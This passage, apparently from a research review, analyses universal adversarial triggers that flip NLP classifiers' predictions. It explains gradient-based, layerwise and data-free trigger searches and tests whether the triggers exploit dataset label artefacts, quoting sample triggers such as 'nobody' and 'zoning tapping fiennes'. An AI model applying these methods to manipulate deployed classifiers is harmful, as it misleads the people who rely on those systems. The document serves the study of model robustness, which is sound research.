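Suppose the vocabulary consists of "the", "nobody" and "guitar", and each embedding has two numbers. The attacker wants a one-word trigger that makes a model classify two entailment pairs, A and B, as contradictions. With "the" in front of the hypothesis, the model assigns contradiction a probability of 20% for both pairs, so the loss is $-\ln 0.2=1.61$.

Raising the first number of the trigger's embedding by 1 adds 1 to the log-odds of a contradiction in both pairs. Raising the second number by 1 adds 1.5 in pair A but subtracts 1 in pair B. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)$ times these weights, which gives $(-0.8,-1.2)$ for A and $(-0.8,\,0.8)$ for B, with an average of $(-0.8,-0.2)$.

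| Word | Embedding | Estimated change, A | Estimated change, B | Average estimate | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| nobody | (3, 1) | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0.43 |
| guitar | (1, 3) | −2.4 | +1.6 | −0.4 | 1.80 |

Replacing "the" with "nobody" changes the embedding by $(2,0)$, so the average estimate is $2\times(-0.8)=-1.6$. For "guitar", the change is $(0,2)$ and the average estimate is $2\times(-0.2)=-0.4$. The search therefore ranks "nobody" first, although "guitar" would be better against pair A alone.

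Step 4 measures the actual loss because the estimates can be wrong, as the last column shows. "Nobody" lowers the loss by 1.18, less than the estimated 1.6, and "guitar" raises it despite an estimated decrease. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the starting word, so estimates based on it can be inaccurate for words far from that starting point.

### Why averaging favours label cues

If $g_x$ is the gradient for input $x$, the average estimate for a word is the same as the average of its estimates for the separate inputs:

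$$(e'-e)^{\top}\left(\frac1N\sum_x g_x\right)=\frac1N\sum_x (e'-e)^{\top}g_x.$$

A word like "guitar", which pushes some inputs towards the target label and others away from it, therefore gets a score near zero. To score well, a word usually has to push most inputs in the same direction, whatever else they contain. A learned label cue does this. If a model has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction, the word raises the probability of that label with almost any premise. In a model that compared the two sentences, the effect would depend more on the premise.

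Inputs that the trigger has already flipped contribute little to the average because, as in fine-tuning, the gradient shrinks as the probability of the target label approaches one. A word with a very strong effect on a minority of inputs can also score well.

However, a high score need not come from an artefact, because the estimate also grows with the distance between the two embeddings. This could favour words with unusual embeddings, perhaps including rare words. Song and colleagues report that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. In a dataset with two equally common labels, a word that occurs 14 times has a z-statistic of at most $\sqrt{14}\approx3.7$, even if all its occurrences carry the same label, which is below the strict threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI.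 This trigger may work through label associations too rare for such a test to confirm, or through something else.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

Tsymboi and colleagues look for a trigger that changes the output of one chosen layer of the model as much as possible, hoping this change will carry through to the prediction. They don't aim for a particular label. The idea comes from *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, in which Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) applied it to image classifiers. They used only 64 photographs to compute a faint pattern that changed one network's predictions for 60% of 50,000 images.

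For a layer $l$, the Jacobian $J_l$ is a matrix that describes how each number in the layer's output responds to small changes in the input embeddings. If the current trigger is $t_n$, the method looks for a new trigger $t$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x}\left\|J_l(t_n\oplus x)\,(t-t_n)\right\|_q^q.$$

This formula adds up the absolute values of the estimated changes in the layer's output, each raised to the power $q$. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the largest changes. The formula contains no labels, so the attacker needs only unlabelled texts.

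The power makes the search more expensive. In the method of Wallace and colleagues, the estimate is a linear function of the new embedding, so one gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary. Here, each word would need its own calculation. Tsymboi and colleagues avoid this by temporarily replacing the choice of a word with probabilities. A table $W$ has one row for each trigger position and one column for each word, and each row adds up to one. If $V$ is the matrix of all embeddings, $WV$ contains the probability-weighted average embedding for each position, and the objective becomes

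$$F_l(W)=\sum_x\left\|J_l(t_n\oplus x)\,(WV-t_n)\right\|_q^q.$$

This function is convex, so a tangent plane at any point $W^*$ lies on or below it. The method starts from equal probabilities for all words and maximises the tangent plane instead of the function:

$$\max_W\;\langle\nabla F_l(W^*),W\rangle .$$

The solution puts all the probability in a row on the word with the largest gradient entry. If the entries for three words are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the best row is (0, 1, 0). Each row therefore selects a single ordinary word, even though the method works with probabilities. To avoid getting stuck on a poor choice, the method takes the words with the ten highest entries for each position, tests them and keeps the trigger with the highest fooling rate.

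Opposite effects do not cancel in this objective. In the worked example, if the layer's output were the log-odds of a contradiction, "nobody" would change it by 2 in both pairs, and "guitar" by 3 in A and −2 in B. With $q=2$, "guitar" would score higher, with $9+4=13$ against $4+4=8$ for "nobody". Trying out the candidates would still favour "nobody", because it changes both predictions and "guitar" changes only one. The search therefore favours words with a consistent effect mainly in the last step, and only if such words make the shortlist.

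For their comparison, Tsymboi and colleagues also adapted the older method to work without labels. It looked for triggers that moved the output probabilities as far as possible from their original values, and also selected them by fooling rate. Their figures for that method therefore don't measure the targeted attack described above. The layerwise method also had many more attempts, because they ran it for 12 layers and six values of $q$ and kept the best result. They estimate that all its runs took 325 hours of GPU time, against 5 for the older method.

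### Searching without data

An attacker may have a model but none of its training data. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) handles this case by first generating inputs. The method starts with a string of "the"s and applies the same word-swapping search to the whole text until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. (One of the paper's formulas maximises the loss at this step, but the description and update rule minimise it.) The paper calls the result a class impression. Varying the length and starting words produces about 300 impressions for SST and 400 for SNLI, and the usual trigger search then runs on these instead of real texts.

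A positive impression for SST begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". For SNLI, the search constructs a premise and a hypothesis together, and the results make no sense to a reader. Triggers from the impressions still worked on real text. On SST's positive reviews, a three-word trigger reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%, as much as a trigger found with real reviews did. A trigger that was optimised on strings of praise and still works on ordinary sentences must depend very little on context, which fits the idea that it exploits a label cue.

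Singla and colleagues motivate their method with Google's sentiment service, which returns only scores and whose training data is private. But both stages of the method need gradients, which such a service does not provide. An attacker would have to find the trigger on another model and hope that it also worked on the service.

### Searching for natural phrases

A reader can easily spot "zoning tapping fiennes", and so can a program that checks for rare words. Song and colleagues therefore search among phrases from a text generator trained on a billion words of English. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a phrase. The search changes these numbers instead of the words, following the gradient that increases the classifier's loss, and stays within a fixed distance of the starting vector because the phrases otherwise become unnatural. After 1,000 steps from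 each of 256 starting points, the team ranks the phrases by

$$m_1+0.05\,m_2,$$

where $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack and $m_2$ measures how unlikely the language model GPT-2 finds the phrase. Lower is better for both.

The new trigger "combined energy efficiency" lowered the LSTM's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%. The original method's trigger, "vividly riveting soar", lowered it further, to 9.1%. When crowdworkers saw only the triggers, 78% of their judgments favoured the new ones as more natural. When they saw whole texts, they accepted 44% of those with a new trigger as natural, compared with 23% for the original method and 83% for unaltered text.

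Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, keep the original search but filter its candidates. The words must fit a common part-of-speech pattern, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and a second term in the score penalises sequences to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. One resulting trigger is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". This method cut accuracy on SST's positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. Their run of the original search, which returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", cut it to 8.6%. Constraints cannot make the best possible trigger stronger, so the improvement probably comes from a more thorough search, with 100 candidates per position and a beam of five.

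### Words that change the correct label

A reader who sees "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a glowing review may reasonably conclude that the text is no longer positive, so a model that answers "negative" has not clearly made a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues already noted that a model should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad". When they allowed only swaps between similar words with the same part of speech, they could fool a sentiment model on just 2% of the SST test sentences it had classified correctly.

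Wallace and colleagues, and later Song and colleagues, guard against this by banning a list of sentiment words. The ban also makes a trigger more informative about artefacts, because the search would otherwise usually find genuine sentiment words such as "lifeless". The search must instead use accidental cues, weaknesses unrelated to labels, or evaluative words missing from the list.

Some sentiment words get into triggers despite the ban. Song and colleagues applied it, but "riveting" still appeared in a trigger. Singla and colleagues report removing sentiment words, yet their trigger with 9.6% accuracy was "useless endurance useless". Arockiaraj and colleagues mention no ban. Tsymboi and colleagues list SST-2 triggers with words such as "worthless" and "enjoyable", and acknowledge that triggers can change the correct label, but did not measure how often this happens. Success rates from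 these experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

Sentiment words are not necessarily the strongest triggers. When Arockiaraj and colleagues put "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews, their model still classified 38% of them correctly. Searching for a trigger made a large difference even when sentiment words were allowed.

In inference tasks, the problem words are often negations. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied it with a RoBERTa model for FEVER, a dataset in which evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Putting "none" in front of a supported claim can turn it into one that the evidence refutes. They added a second term to the estimate for each candidate word:

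$$(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}L+(o'-o)^{\top}\nabla_{o}L'.$$

Here $L'$ is the loss of a separate model that compares the meaning of the claim with and without the trigger, and $o$ and $o'$ are that model's embeddings. The new term penalises trigger words that change the claim's meaning.

The change reduced the number of negation words among the 18 strongest triggers from eight to one. It also made the triggers much weaker: on supported claims, the model's F1 score was 0.94 without a trigger, 0.06 on average with triggers aimed at "refutes", and 0.70 with triggers from the new search. Some of the original success must have come from claims whose correct label had changed. The experiment cannot measure how much, because a negation word may be a strong label cue as well as changing the meaning, and the new term discourages it either way.

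Atanasova and colleagues then had GPT-2 write complete claims around the trigger words. With "already" among the triggers, GPT-2 produced "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize", which the model under attack misclassified. These claims read well, but each fits only one piece of evidence, so the attack is no longer a fixed string that works on any input.

### Class accuracy and fooling rate

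Wallace and colleagues measure accuracy within one class. Tsymboi and colleagues instead use the fooling rate over all classes, a metric they took from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), a study of image classifiers.

The same trigger can look much weaker when measured by its fooling rate than by the drop in accuracy on one class. "Zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews by 57 points. If half of the reviews are positive and the trigger only changes predictions from positive to negative, the positive reviews contribute about 29 points to the fooling rate. The model originally classified 86.6% of negative reviews correctly, so at most 13.4% of them can change to "negative", which adds at most 7 points. The fooling rate would be between 29% and 35%. Overall accuracy would fall by 22 to 29 points, because changing a prediction on a negative review corrects an error.

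The fooling rate also has a ceiling for triggers that push predictions toward a single label. If a model already predicts that label for a share $s$ of the inputs, a trigger that makes it always predict the label has a fooling rate of $1-s$. This ceiling is about 50% for SST-2 and QNLI and about 67% for MNLI. The best triggers that Tsymboi and colleagues found for SST-2 and QNLI have fooling rates of 48% to 53%, which could mean that the models predicted the same label for nearly every input.

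A fooling rate alone cannot confirm the artefact explanation, because it does not show which label the predictions changed to. If "never" works because it is a cue for contradiction, it should change the model's predictions from entailment to contradiction, not to neutral, and leave its predictions on existing contradictions largely unchanged.

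## Triggers and artefacts in SNLI

SNLI offers more direct evidence than any other dataset that triggers exploit artefacts. Trigger words tend to move predictions to the label they are cues for. When Wallace and colleagues put "never" in front of the hypotheses of SNLI's entailment examples, one model labelled 95.9% of the pairs as contradictions. When they used "sad" instead, which SNLI's workers wrote mostly in neutral hypotheses, the same model labelled 94.2% as neutral.

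### One word in front of the hypothesis

Wallace and colleagues searched for single-word triggers using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA (Decomposable Attention, a small network that matches the words of the two sentences). They then tested the words on both models and on a third that was not used in the search, DA with ELMo. ELMo gives a word a different vector in each context. The table shows accuracy on entailment examples and the label DA predicted most often.

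| Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo | DA's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% | entailment (89.5%) |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% | contradiction (99.4%) |
| never | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.15% | contradiction (95.9%) |
| sad | 1.51% | 0.50% | 0.71% | neutral (94.2%) |
| scared | 1.13% | 0.74% | 1.01% | neutral (94.3%) |
| championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% | neutral (98.4%) |

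With "nobody" prepended, ESIM correctly classified only about one entailment example in the test set. A model trained on SNLI can learn to treat the word as decisive because "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in a contradiction, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*.

The five words lowered the ELMo model's accuracy by 90.3 points on average, slightly more than ESIM's (88.7) or DA's (89.0). The three models differ in their design or their word vectors, but they were all trained on SNLI, so the dataset is a plausible cause of these drops.

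The trigger "nobody" also reduced accuracy on neutral examples, to 0.5% for ESIM and 13.6% for the ELMo model. Accuracy on contradictions fell much less. The most damaging trigger, "joyously", reduced it from about 85% to between 60.7% and 73.3% across the three models.

### From triggers to PMI, and from PMI to triggers

To compare the triggers with SNLI's artefacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in the hypotheses by their PMI with each label. They then looked up the percentiles of ten trigger words for each target label. A word at the 99th percentile has a higher PMI with the label than 99% of the vocabulary.

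| Target label | Lowest percentile | Highest percentile | Words below the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 97.11 ("none") | 100.0 ("nobody") | none |
| neutral | 27.23 ("adoptive") | 100.0 ("winning") | "adoptive", "underpaid" |
| entailment | 22.10 ("conspicuous") | 99.99 ("least") | "conspicuous", "environments", "exert", "abilities", "calories" |

Ten words picked at random would average about the 50th percentile, so chance cannot explain the contradiction list. Triggers and artefacts agree most closely where the attack is strongest, since the exceptions are mostly in the entailment list and triggers aimed at entailment hardly work.

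Low percentiles are also hard to interpret for rare words. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to each count before computing PMI, to keep rare words from dominating the ranking. A word that occurs five times, always in entailments, then has an adjusted entailment share of 105/305, or 34.4%, barely above the one third it would have with no occurrences. "Conspicuous" may have occurred too few times for its rank to be informative.

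The z-statistic gives a partial check, because it takes frequency into account. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each SNLI label, leaving out very common function words. The contradiction list includes the triggers "nobody", "nothing", "cats", "sleeps" and "sleeping", but not "aliens" or "zombies", which are probably too rare to score highly.

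The triggers' high PMI ranks do not prove that the words are effective because of their association with the label. The search favours words with unusual embeddings. Workers put words like "zombies" in false hypotheses because such words are out of place in a description of a photograph, and that could also give them unusual embeddings. It is also possible that most high-PMI words have no effect and the search happened to find the few that do.

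Wallace and colleagues therefore also started from the word counts. They took "no", "tv" and "naked" from the top of the PMI ranking for contradiction and put each in front of the entailed hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. This is stronger evidence than the percentiles because they chose the words without using the model. The search could not have favoured the words for some other property, and the prediction that they would work could easily have failed. The result also means that an attacker who has the dataset can find triggers without access to the model.

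The test was small, however. It covered three words, one model and one direction, and Wallace and colleagues report no comparison with low-PMI words.

Another objection is that adding "no" or "nobody" may make "contradiction" the correct label, a problem Atanasova and colleagues raised about negation words in fact-checking. But "tv" is not a negation word, and it lowered DA's accuracy more than "no" did. Adding "tv" could still make "contradiction" correct if SNLI's workers assumed that a caption lists everything important in the photograph, so that a television it does not mention must be absent. This requires a generous reading of a stray "tv" in front of a sentence, but only human labels for the altered pairs would show how often the correct label changes.

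### Cues recovered from the model

Singla and colleagues approached the link from the model's side, starting with the class impressions that their method, MINIMAL, generates for each label. They measured how informative the words in these impressions are by the entropy of the label given the word $w$:

$$H(Y\mid w)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid w)\log_2 p(y\mid w).$$

A word that occurs equally often with each of SNLI's three labels has the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that "Nobody" occurs with the contradiction label 93% of the time in SNLI. If the other 7% is split equally between the other two labels, the word's entropy is 0.44 bits.

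Words from the impressions had lower average entropy than 350 words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The familiar artefacts "naked", "sleeping" and "tv" all ranked above the 99.9th percentile by PMI with contradiction, but the average percentile of the impression words was only 68 to 71, depending on the label. The impressions therefore contain more artefacts than chance would produce, along with many words that are weak cues or not cues at all. However, entropy ignores frequency, so a word that occurs only once scores zero, the lowest possible value.

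Singla and colleagues then put words from the impressions in front of real hypotheses. Adding "nap", from a contradiction impression, cut ESIM's accuracy on entailments from 91% to 2%. They also searched for triggers using impressions built from hypotheses alone. The resulting words "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats" cut accuracy on entailments to below 1%, about as low as triggers found using both sentences did. A search without premises can only find words that work independently of the premise, as a learned label cue should.

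### A check on contract clauses

Choosing triggers by word counts also works outside natural language inference, but less well. Xu and colleagues used eight LMI words to lower a legal BERT model's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 60%: "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights" and "please". The PMI words, which included "berlin", "android" and "organiser", were less effective.

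The best eight-word trigger from a gradient search lowered accuracy to 12.8%. The LMI words lowered it by about 30% as much. The searched triggers contain many courtroom words, such as "testify", "witness" and "opponent", and the eight-word ones share only "person" with the LMI list. Perhaps the model learned to react to such words from the legal texts in its pre-training data. The strongest label cues in the fine-tuning data account for only part of this model's weakness.

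The cues also differ in kind, because nobody chose words to fit a label. Legal experts labelled clauses that companies had already written. "Payment" may indicate a fair clause because many ordinary clauses deal with payments. The study supports a link between label cues and triggers, but not between triggers and the habits of crowdworkers.

### What an arbitrary word does

The success of "tv" would mean little if any word had the same effect, and ESIM's entailment predictions are very fragile. In the random-word test by Song and colleagues, ESIM correctly classified 0.4% of entailments, 17.4% of neutral examples and 61.5% of contradictions when given the most damaging of 256 three-word strings for each label. Choosing the most damaging string is itself a crude search, though, and may well find strings that contain label cues.

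Arockiaraj and colleagues also tested hand-picked words, apparently on the same ESIM model. "Spaghetti" reduced accuracy on entailments from 91.0% to 19.6% but raised it on contradictions from 79.5% to 89.7%, so it evidently makes the model more likely to predict "contradiction". "Because", one of SNLI's cues for neutral, raised accuracy on neutral examples from 88.1% to 95.7%. These gains suggest that the words favour particular labels, since a word that merely confused the model should lower accuracy on every label.

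*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) provides a better control by comparing triggers with words drawn at random from SNLI's vocabulary. Verma and Agarwal searched for the triggers on ESIM and tested them on ELECTRA-small, which they had fine-tuned on SNLI. The table shows ELECTRA's accuracy for each label.

| Correct label | No trigger | Random words | Searched triggers |
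|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.23% | 71.20% | 25.78% |
| neutral | 86.70% | 83.98% | 25.76% |
| contradiction | 91.06% | 91.57% | 83.63% |

On entailment examples, random words lowered accuracy by 19 points and searched triggers lowered it by 64, so about 45 points of the drop depend on which word the attacker uses. The neutral examples show word-specific effects most clearly, because random words lowered accuracy by only three points, while searched triggers lowered it by 61 and led ELECTRA to predict "contradiction" 73.6% of the time.

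The searched words were also much stronger label cues than the random words. In SNLI, "nobody" and "cats" each appear in contradictions 96% of the time, and "joyously" always appears with a neutral label. For the random words that Verma and Agarwal list, such as "diners" and "road", the most common label accounts for 38% to 62% of uses. The two groups may differ in other ways, since the team did not match them for frequency or meaning.

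When random words caused ELECTRA to misclassify entailments, it labelled most of them neutral. A model that relies on word overlap would behave this way, because adding a word that is not in the premise reduces the overlap. Part of the attack's success on entailments may therefore come from overlap bias rather than from the artefact that PMI measures.

ELECTRA kept about a quarter of its correct answers on entailments, whereas ESIM kept almost none. Pre-training may have made ELECTRA less dependent on single words, or the triggers may fit ESIM better because the search used that model. Searching for triggers with ELECTRA would show which explanation is correct.

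### Why contradictions resist

The impression words of Singla and colleagues show most fully which labels it is hard to move a model's predictions away from and which it is hard to move them to. The table shows ESIM's accuracy with the three most effective words for each combination of labels. Singla and colleagues say in their discussion that adding entailment words to contradictions lowers accuracy from 91% to less than 10%. But 91% is ESIM's accuracy on entailments, so the table lists this drop as the effect of adding contradiction words to entailments.

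| Source of the added word | On entailments (91% without it) | On neutral examples (88%) | On contradictions (79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment impressions | | 68–83% | 70–71% |
| neutral impressions | 0.1–0.9% | | 65–69% |
| contradiction impressions | 2–9% | 9–21% | |

Wallace and colleagues attribute the resistance to overlap bias, which a fixed trigger cannot exploit. To raise the overlap for every pair, the attacker would have to copy words from each premise, so the trigger would vary with the input.

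This explains why entailment is hard to reach. It fits the top row of the table, where entailment words have little effect on either neutral examples or contradictions. But it does not explain why contradictions so rarely become neutral, since that change needs no extra overlap. In DA, "joyously" raised the share of contradictions labelled neutral only from 10.1% to 29.0%, whereas "championship" turned 98.4% of entailments neutral.

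Verma and Agarwal instead suggest that contradictions' own giveaway words protect them from triggers. If a hypothesis already contains "sleeping", a prefix like "joyously" has to outweigh it. They report that the five words most strongly correlated with contradiction occur 312 times in total, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. The figures in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* follow the same order. Among words that come with one label at least 80% of the time, the seven most frequent for contradiction occur 3,993 times, compared with 1,915 for neutral and 386 for entailment.

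However, these words are too rare to protect most contradictions. Together, the five with the highest PMI in Gururangan and colleagues' ranking occur in at most 6.2% of SNLI's contradictions, yet ELECTRA still classified 83.6% correctly under attack. The explanation can hold only if many weaker cues add up, or if the model also detects that the hypothesis conflicts with the premise.

A third possibility is that some of the predictions changed by "sad" and "scared" are correct. *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses natural logic, which derives the label from how the words of the hypothesis relate to those of the premise, for example as more general or more specific terms. "A dog runs" entails "an animal runs" but not "a sad animal runs", because nothing in the premise supports the added detail. However, "a dog runs" contradicts both "a dog sleeps" and "a sad dog sleeps". A model that treats the trigger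 as an extra detail should therefore stop predicting entailment for many examples but still predict contradiction where it did before. This possibility does not explain why "nobody" turns neutral examples into contradictions.

The resistance is also limited to short triggers. Song and colleagues found that the original search method reduced ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 47.2% with the three words "humans possesses energies", and to 13.4% with the five words "mammals tall beings interact near". "Humans", "mammals" and "near" are all strong cues for entailment, yet adding the five words would usually lower overlap, from 1 to 7/12 for a seven-word hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether ESIM labelled the altered pairs as entailment or neutral. If it chose entailment, enough cues can overcome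 the loss of overlap, but if it chose neutral, the explanation by Wallace and colleagues still holds.

Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would add words from each item's premise to its hypothesis while keeping the contradiction intact. Many predictions should then change from contradiction to entailment if low overlap was preventing this, but few should if giveaway words were. The second would divide contradictions by whether a hypothesis-only classifier recognises them, and compare groups with equal overlap. If giveaway words prevent the change, a trigger should reduce accuracy much more on the contradictions that the classifier misses. Human labels for the altered pairs would show how many of the unchanged predictions are correct.

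### Where word associations fall short

Wallace and colleagues got a much weaker result from PMI on SQuAD, where models find answers to questions in a paragraph. They put a trigger containing a false answer in front of each paragraph and counted how often BiDAF, a question-answering network, returned exactly that answer. For "where" questions, for example, the false answer was "new york". They used the search to choose the words around it.

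For the PMI test, they counted the words that occur within four words of the correct answer to each type of question. They drew the surrounding words at random from the top ten, repeated this 20 times and kept the trigger with the best average result on five models. The table compares success rates on BiDAF.

| Question type | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
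| who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| when | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

High-PMI words nearly doubled the success rate for "who" questions but made little difference for the other types. Only some of the words that the search found have high PMI. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question, but "how", which is in the same trigger, never appears in that position in the data.

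The comparison is somewhat biased against the PMI words, because 20 random draws are a much weaker search than one guided by gradients, and word order matters. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words of the "why" trigger found by gradient search, its success rate fell from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. A better arrangement of high-PMI words might therefore have worked too. Order played no part on SNLI, because a single word was enough.

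In another test of the SQuAD triggers, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?". The triggers then succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". BiDAF seems to select a phrase of the right type, such as a date or a place, and the trigger supplies one in a convincing context. This is also a shortcut, but it depends on matching the answer to the question, and counts of individual words cannot capture that match.

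## Triggers on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI, and what else could explain them

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues took words from a PMI ranking and showed that they worked as triggers. The evidence for the GLUE tasks is less direct because Tsymboi and colleagues searched for triggers first and looked up the words' PMI afterwards. Their results are therefore relevant to the weak form of the artefact explanation (triggers resemble artefacts) but cannot test the strong form (triggers would fail without artefacts). Results on SST-2 are also harder to interpret because its strongest label cues are words like "worthless", which a model should react to.

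### Fooling rates on five tasks

Tsymboi and colleagues attacked the base-sized versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used SST-2, QNLI, matched MNLI and two smaller GLUE tasks: MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and RTE, an inference task with two labels. They left out CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, because a nonsensical prefix would make most grammatical sentences ungrammatical and so change the correct answer. They searched for triggers on each task's validation set and measured the fooling rate on its test set.

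The table gives the percentage of predictions changed by the best trigger of up to one, three and six tokens (words or pieces of words). It combines results from the layerwise search and the adapted older search because the two did about equally well. The last column gives the highest percentage a trigger could change by forcing one label on every input, if the model normally predicts each label about as often as it occurs.

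| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT | Limit for one forced label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 29.7 / 44.6 / 50.8 | 28.4 / 45.9 / 53.1 | 29.7 / 46.4 / 50.6 | about 50 |
| QNLI | 26.2 / 47.2 / 50.8 | 14.7 / 44.9 / 48.3 | 37.5 / 50.8 / 52.5 | about 50 |
| MNLI, matched | 32.0 / 38.4 / 38.4 | 8.2 / 33.0 / 33.1 | 18.5 / 25.8 / 34.8 | about 67 |
| MRPC | 15.4 / 70.6 / 70.8 | 4.9 / 68.5 / 69.5 | 11.4 / 54.8 / 67.6 | about 68 |
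| RTE | 4.7 / 8.5 / 11.2 | 6.3 / 13.6 / 16.3 | 4.9 / 11.9 / 17.7 | about 50 |

Single-word triggers are much less effective here than in the SNLI experiments, where "nobody" alone made ESIM misclassify almost all entailment and neutral examples. Most rates rise steeply as triggers lengthen to three tokens, then level off by five or six. The search does not always find the best trigger of a given length. BERT's best trigger on MNLI is the two-word "neither nor". None of the longer triggers beat it, although adding a harmless word to "neither nor" should have worked about as well.

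### What the plateaus mean

On SST-2 and QNLI, the rates level off close to 50%, the limit for a trigger that forces one label. But a trigger that made the model's predictions random would also change half of them.

MRPC separates the two possibilities. About 68% of its pairs are paraphrases. Forcing "not a paraphrase" on every pair would therefore change around 68% of a model's predictions, while random answers, with both labels equally likely, would change 50%. The best rates for the three models are 67.6%, 69.5% and 70.8%, so on MRPC the triggers almost certainly force one label. The same probably holds for SST-2 and QNLI, where a rate of 50% would then mean that the attack succeeded almost completely in one direction. (A rate can slightly exceed the limit if a model's predictions are not perfectly balanced, or if the trigger also changes a few in the other direction.)

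A strong label cue would have this effect, but so would any other string that the model associates with one answer. The plateaus therefore show that the triggers do more than confuse the model, but not that artefacts are responsible.

The MNLI rates are only 33% to 38%, about half of the limit. Entailments make up 35% of MNLI's development items, so a trigger that changed every prediction of entailment and no others would have about this fooling rate. That would match SNLI, where entailments were easy to change and contradictions were hard to change. But Tsymboi and colleagues do not report the rates by label, so other combinations of changed predictions are possible.

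RTE's rates never exceed 18%. The artefact explanation can account for this, because RTE has only about 2,500 training items, and Gardner and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model had learned hardly any links between single words and labels from them. But MRPC, with only about 3,700 training pairs, has the highest rates of all. Adding stray words to one of two sentences makes them less alike, which is a fair reason to doubt that they are paraphrases, so MRPC models may change their answers without relying on an artefact. The search on RTE also had only 277 validation items, fewer than for any other task.

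### What ranks would random words get?

Tsymboi and colleagues took the five best triggers of each length and ranked their words by PMI within the vocabulary. They report high ranks for SST-2, QNLI and MRPC, and conclude that their triggers follow the pattern Wallace and colleagues found on SNLI.

They give no ranks for MNLI, although its artefacts are the best known of any GLUE task. The MNLI triggers they list, such as "but neither", "remarkably neither" and "Never nor", do look like artefacts, since "never" is a known cue for contradiction. But a trigger full of negations may also change the correct label, and because the examples were selected, we cannot tell how typical these words are.

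For the tasks with two labels, the published ranks are hard to judge without knowing how random words would rank. If the two labels are equally common, the ranking for one is the reverse of the other, and a word's two percentiles add up to 100. In the SST-2 results for ALBERT, "irrelevant" is at 93.76 for negative and 6.30 for positive, "whether" at 97.22 and 2.78, and "behalf" at 19.60 and 81.14.

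A random word has an average percentile of 50 for a given label, but an average of 75 for whichever label suits it better. The tables appear to list only the ten highest words for each label, which raises the expected figure further. If the triggers contain $n$ different words and these are no better than random, the average percentile of the top ten is

$$100\left(1-\frac{5.5}{n+1}\right),$$

or 89 for 50 words and 95 for 100. On QNLI, the six lists (two labels for each of three models) have averages between 88 and 96. Five triggers of each length contain at most 105 tokens, an unknown number of them repeated. BERT's two QNLI lists have no word in common, so there must be at least 20 words. If there are only 20, their ranks are far above chance, because all of them are near one end of the ranking or the other. If there are about 70, random words would do as well.

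Tsymboi and colleagues used the same smoothing as Wallace and colleagues. This smoothing pulls rare words towards the middle of the ranking, so common words tend to rank closer to the top or bottom. A fair comparison would need random words that are as common as the trigger words.

The QNLI words are more informative than their ranks. Eight of the ten words that ALBERT's triggers share with the label "yes" are numbers, such as "70%" and "3,500". For RoBERTa, the top two are "billion" and "kilometres", both above the 99.9th percentile. This fits the suspicion that a number in a QNLI pair makes "yes" more likely, whether or not it answers the question. "Why" and "how" rank above the 98th percentile for "no", which may reflect a real property of the questions, since a single sentence contains an explanation less often than a date. The trigger "how MUCH mountains Cass" could change the meaning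 of a question if it is placed in front. Tsymboi and colleagues do not specify which of the two texts receives the trigger, or whether the PMI counts cover both.

On SST-2, the ranks clearly exceed chance. ALBERT's two lists overlap so much that they must cover just 11 words, and seven of these are above the 90th percentile for negative, compared with about one expected by chance. But most of the highly ranked words express a reviewer's opinion. BERT's list for negative begins with "worst", "stupid", "fails" and "poor", and RoBERTa's list for positive begins with "powerful", "enjoyable" and "beautiful". These would rank high in any collection of film reviews, however carefully made. The better candidates for artefacts are "whether" and "unless", which recur in the triggers for ALBERT and have no obvious sentiment.

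### Why attacks on higher layers work better

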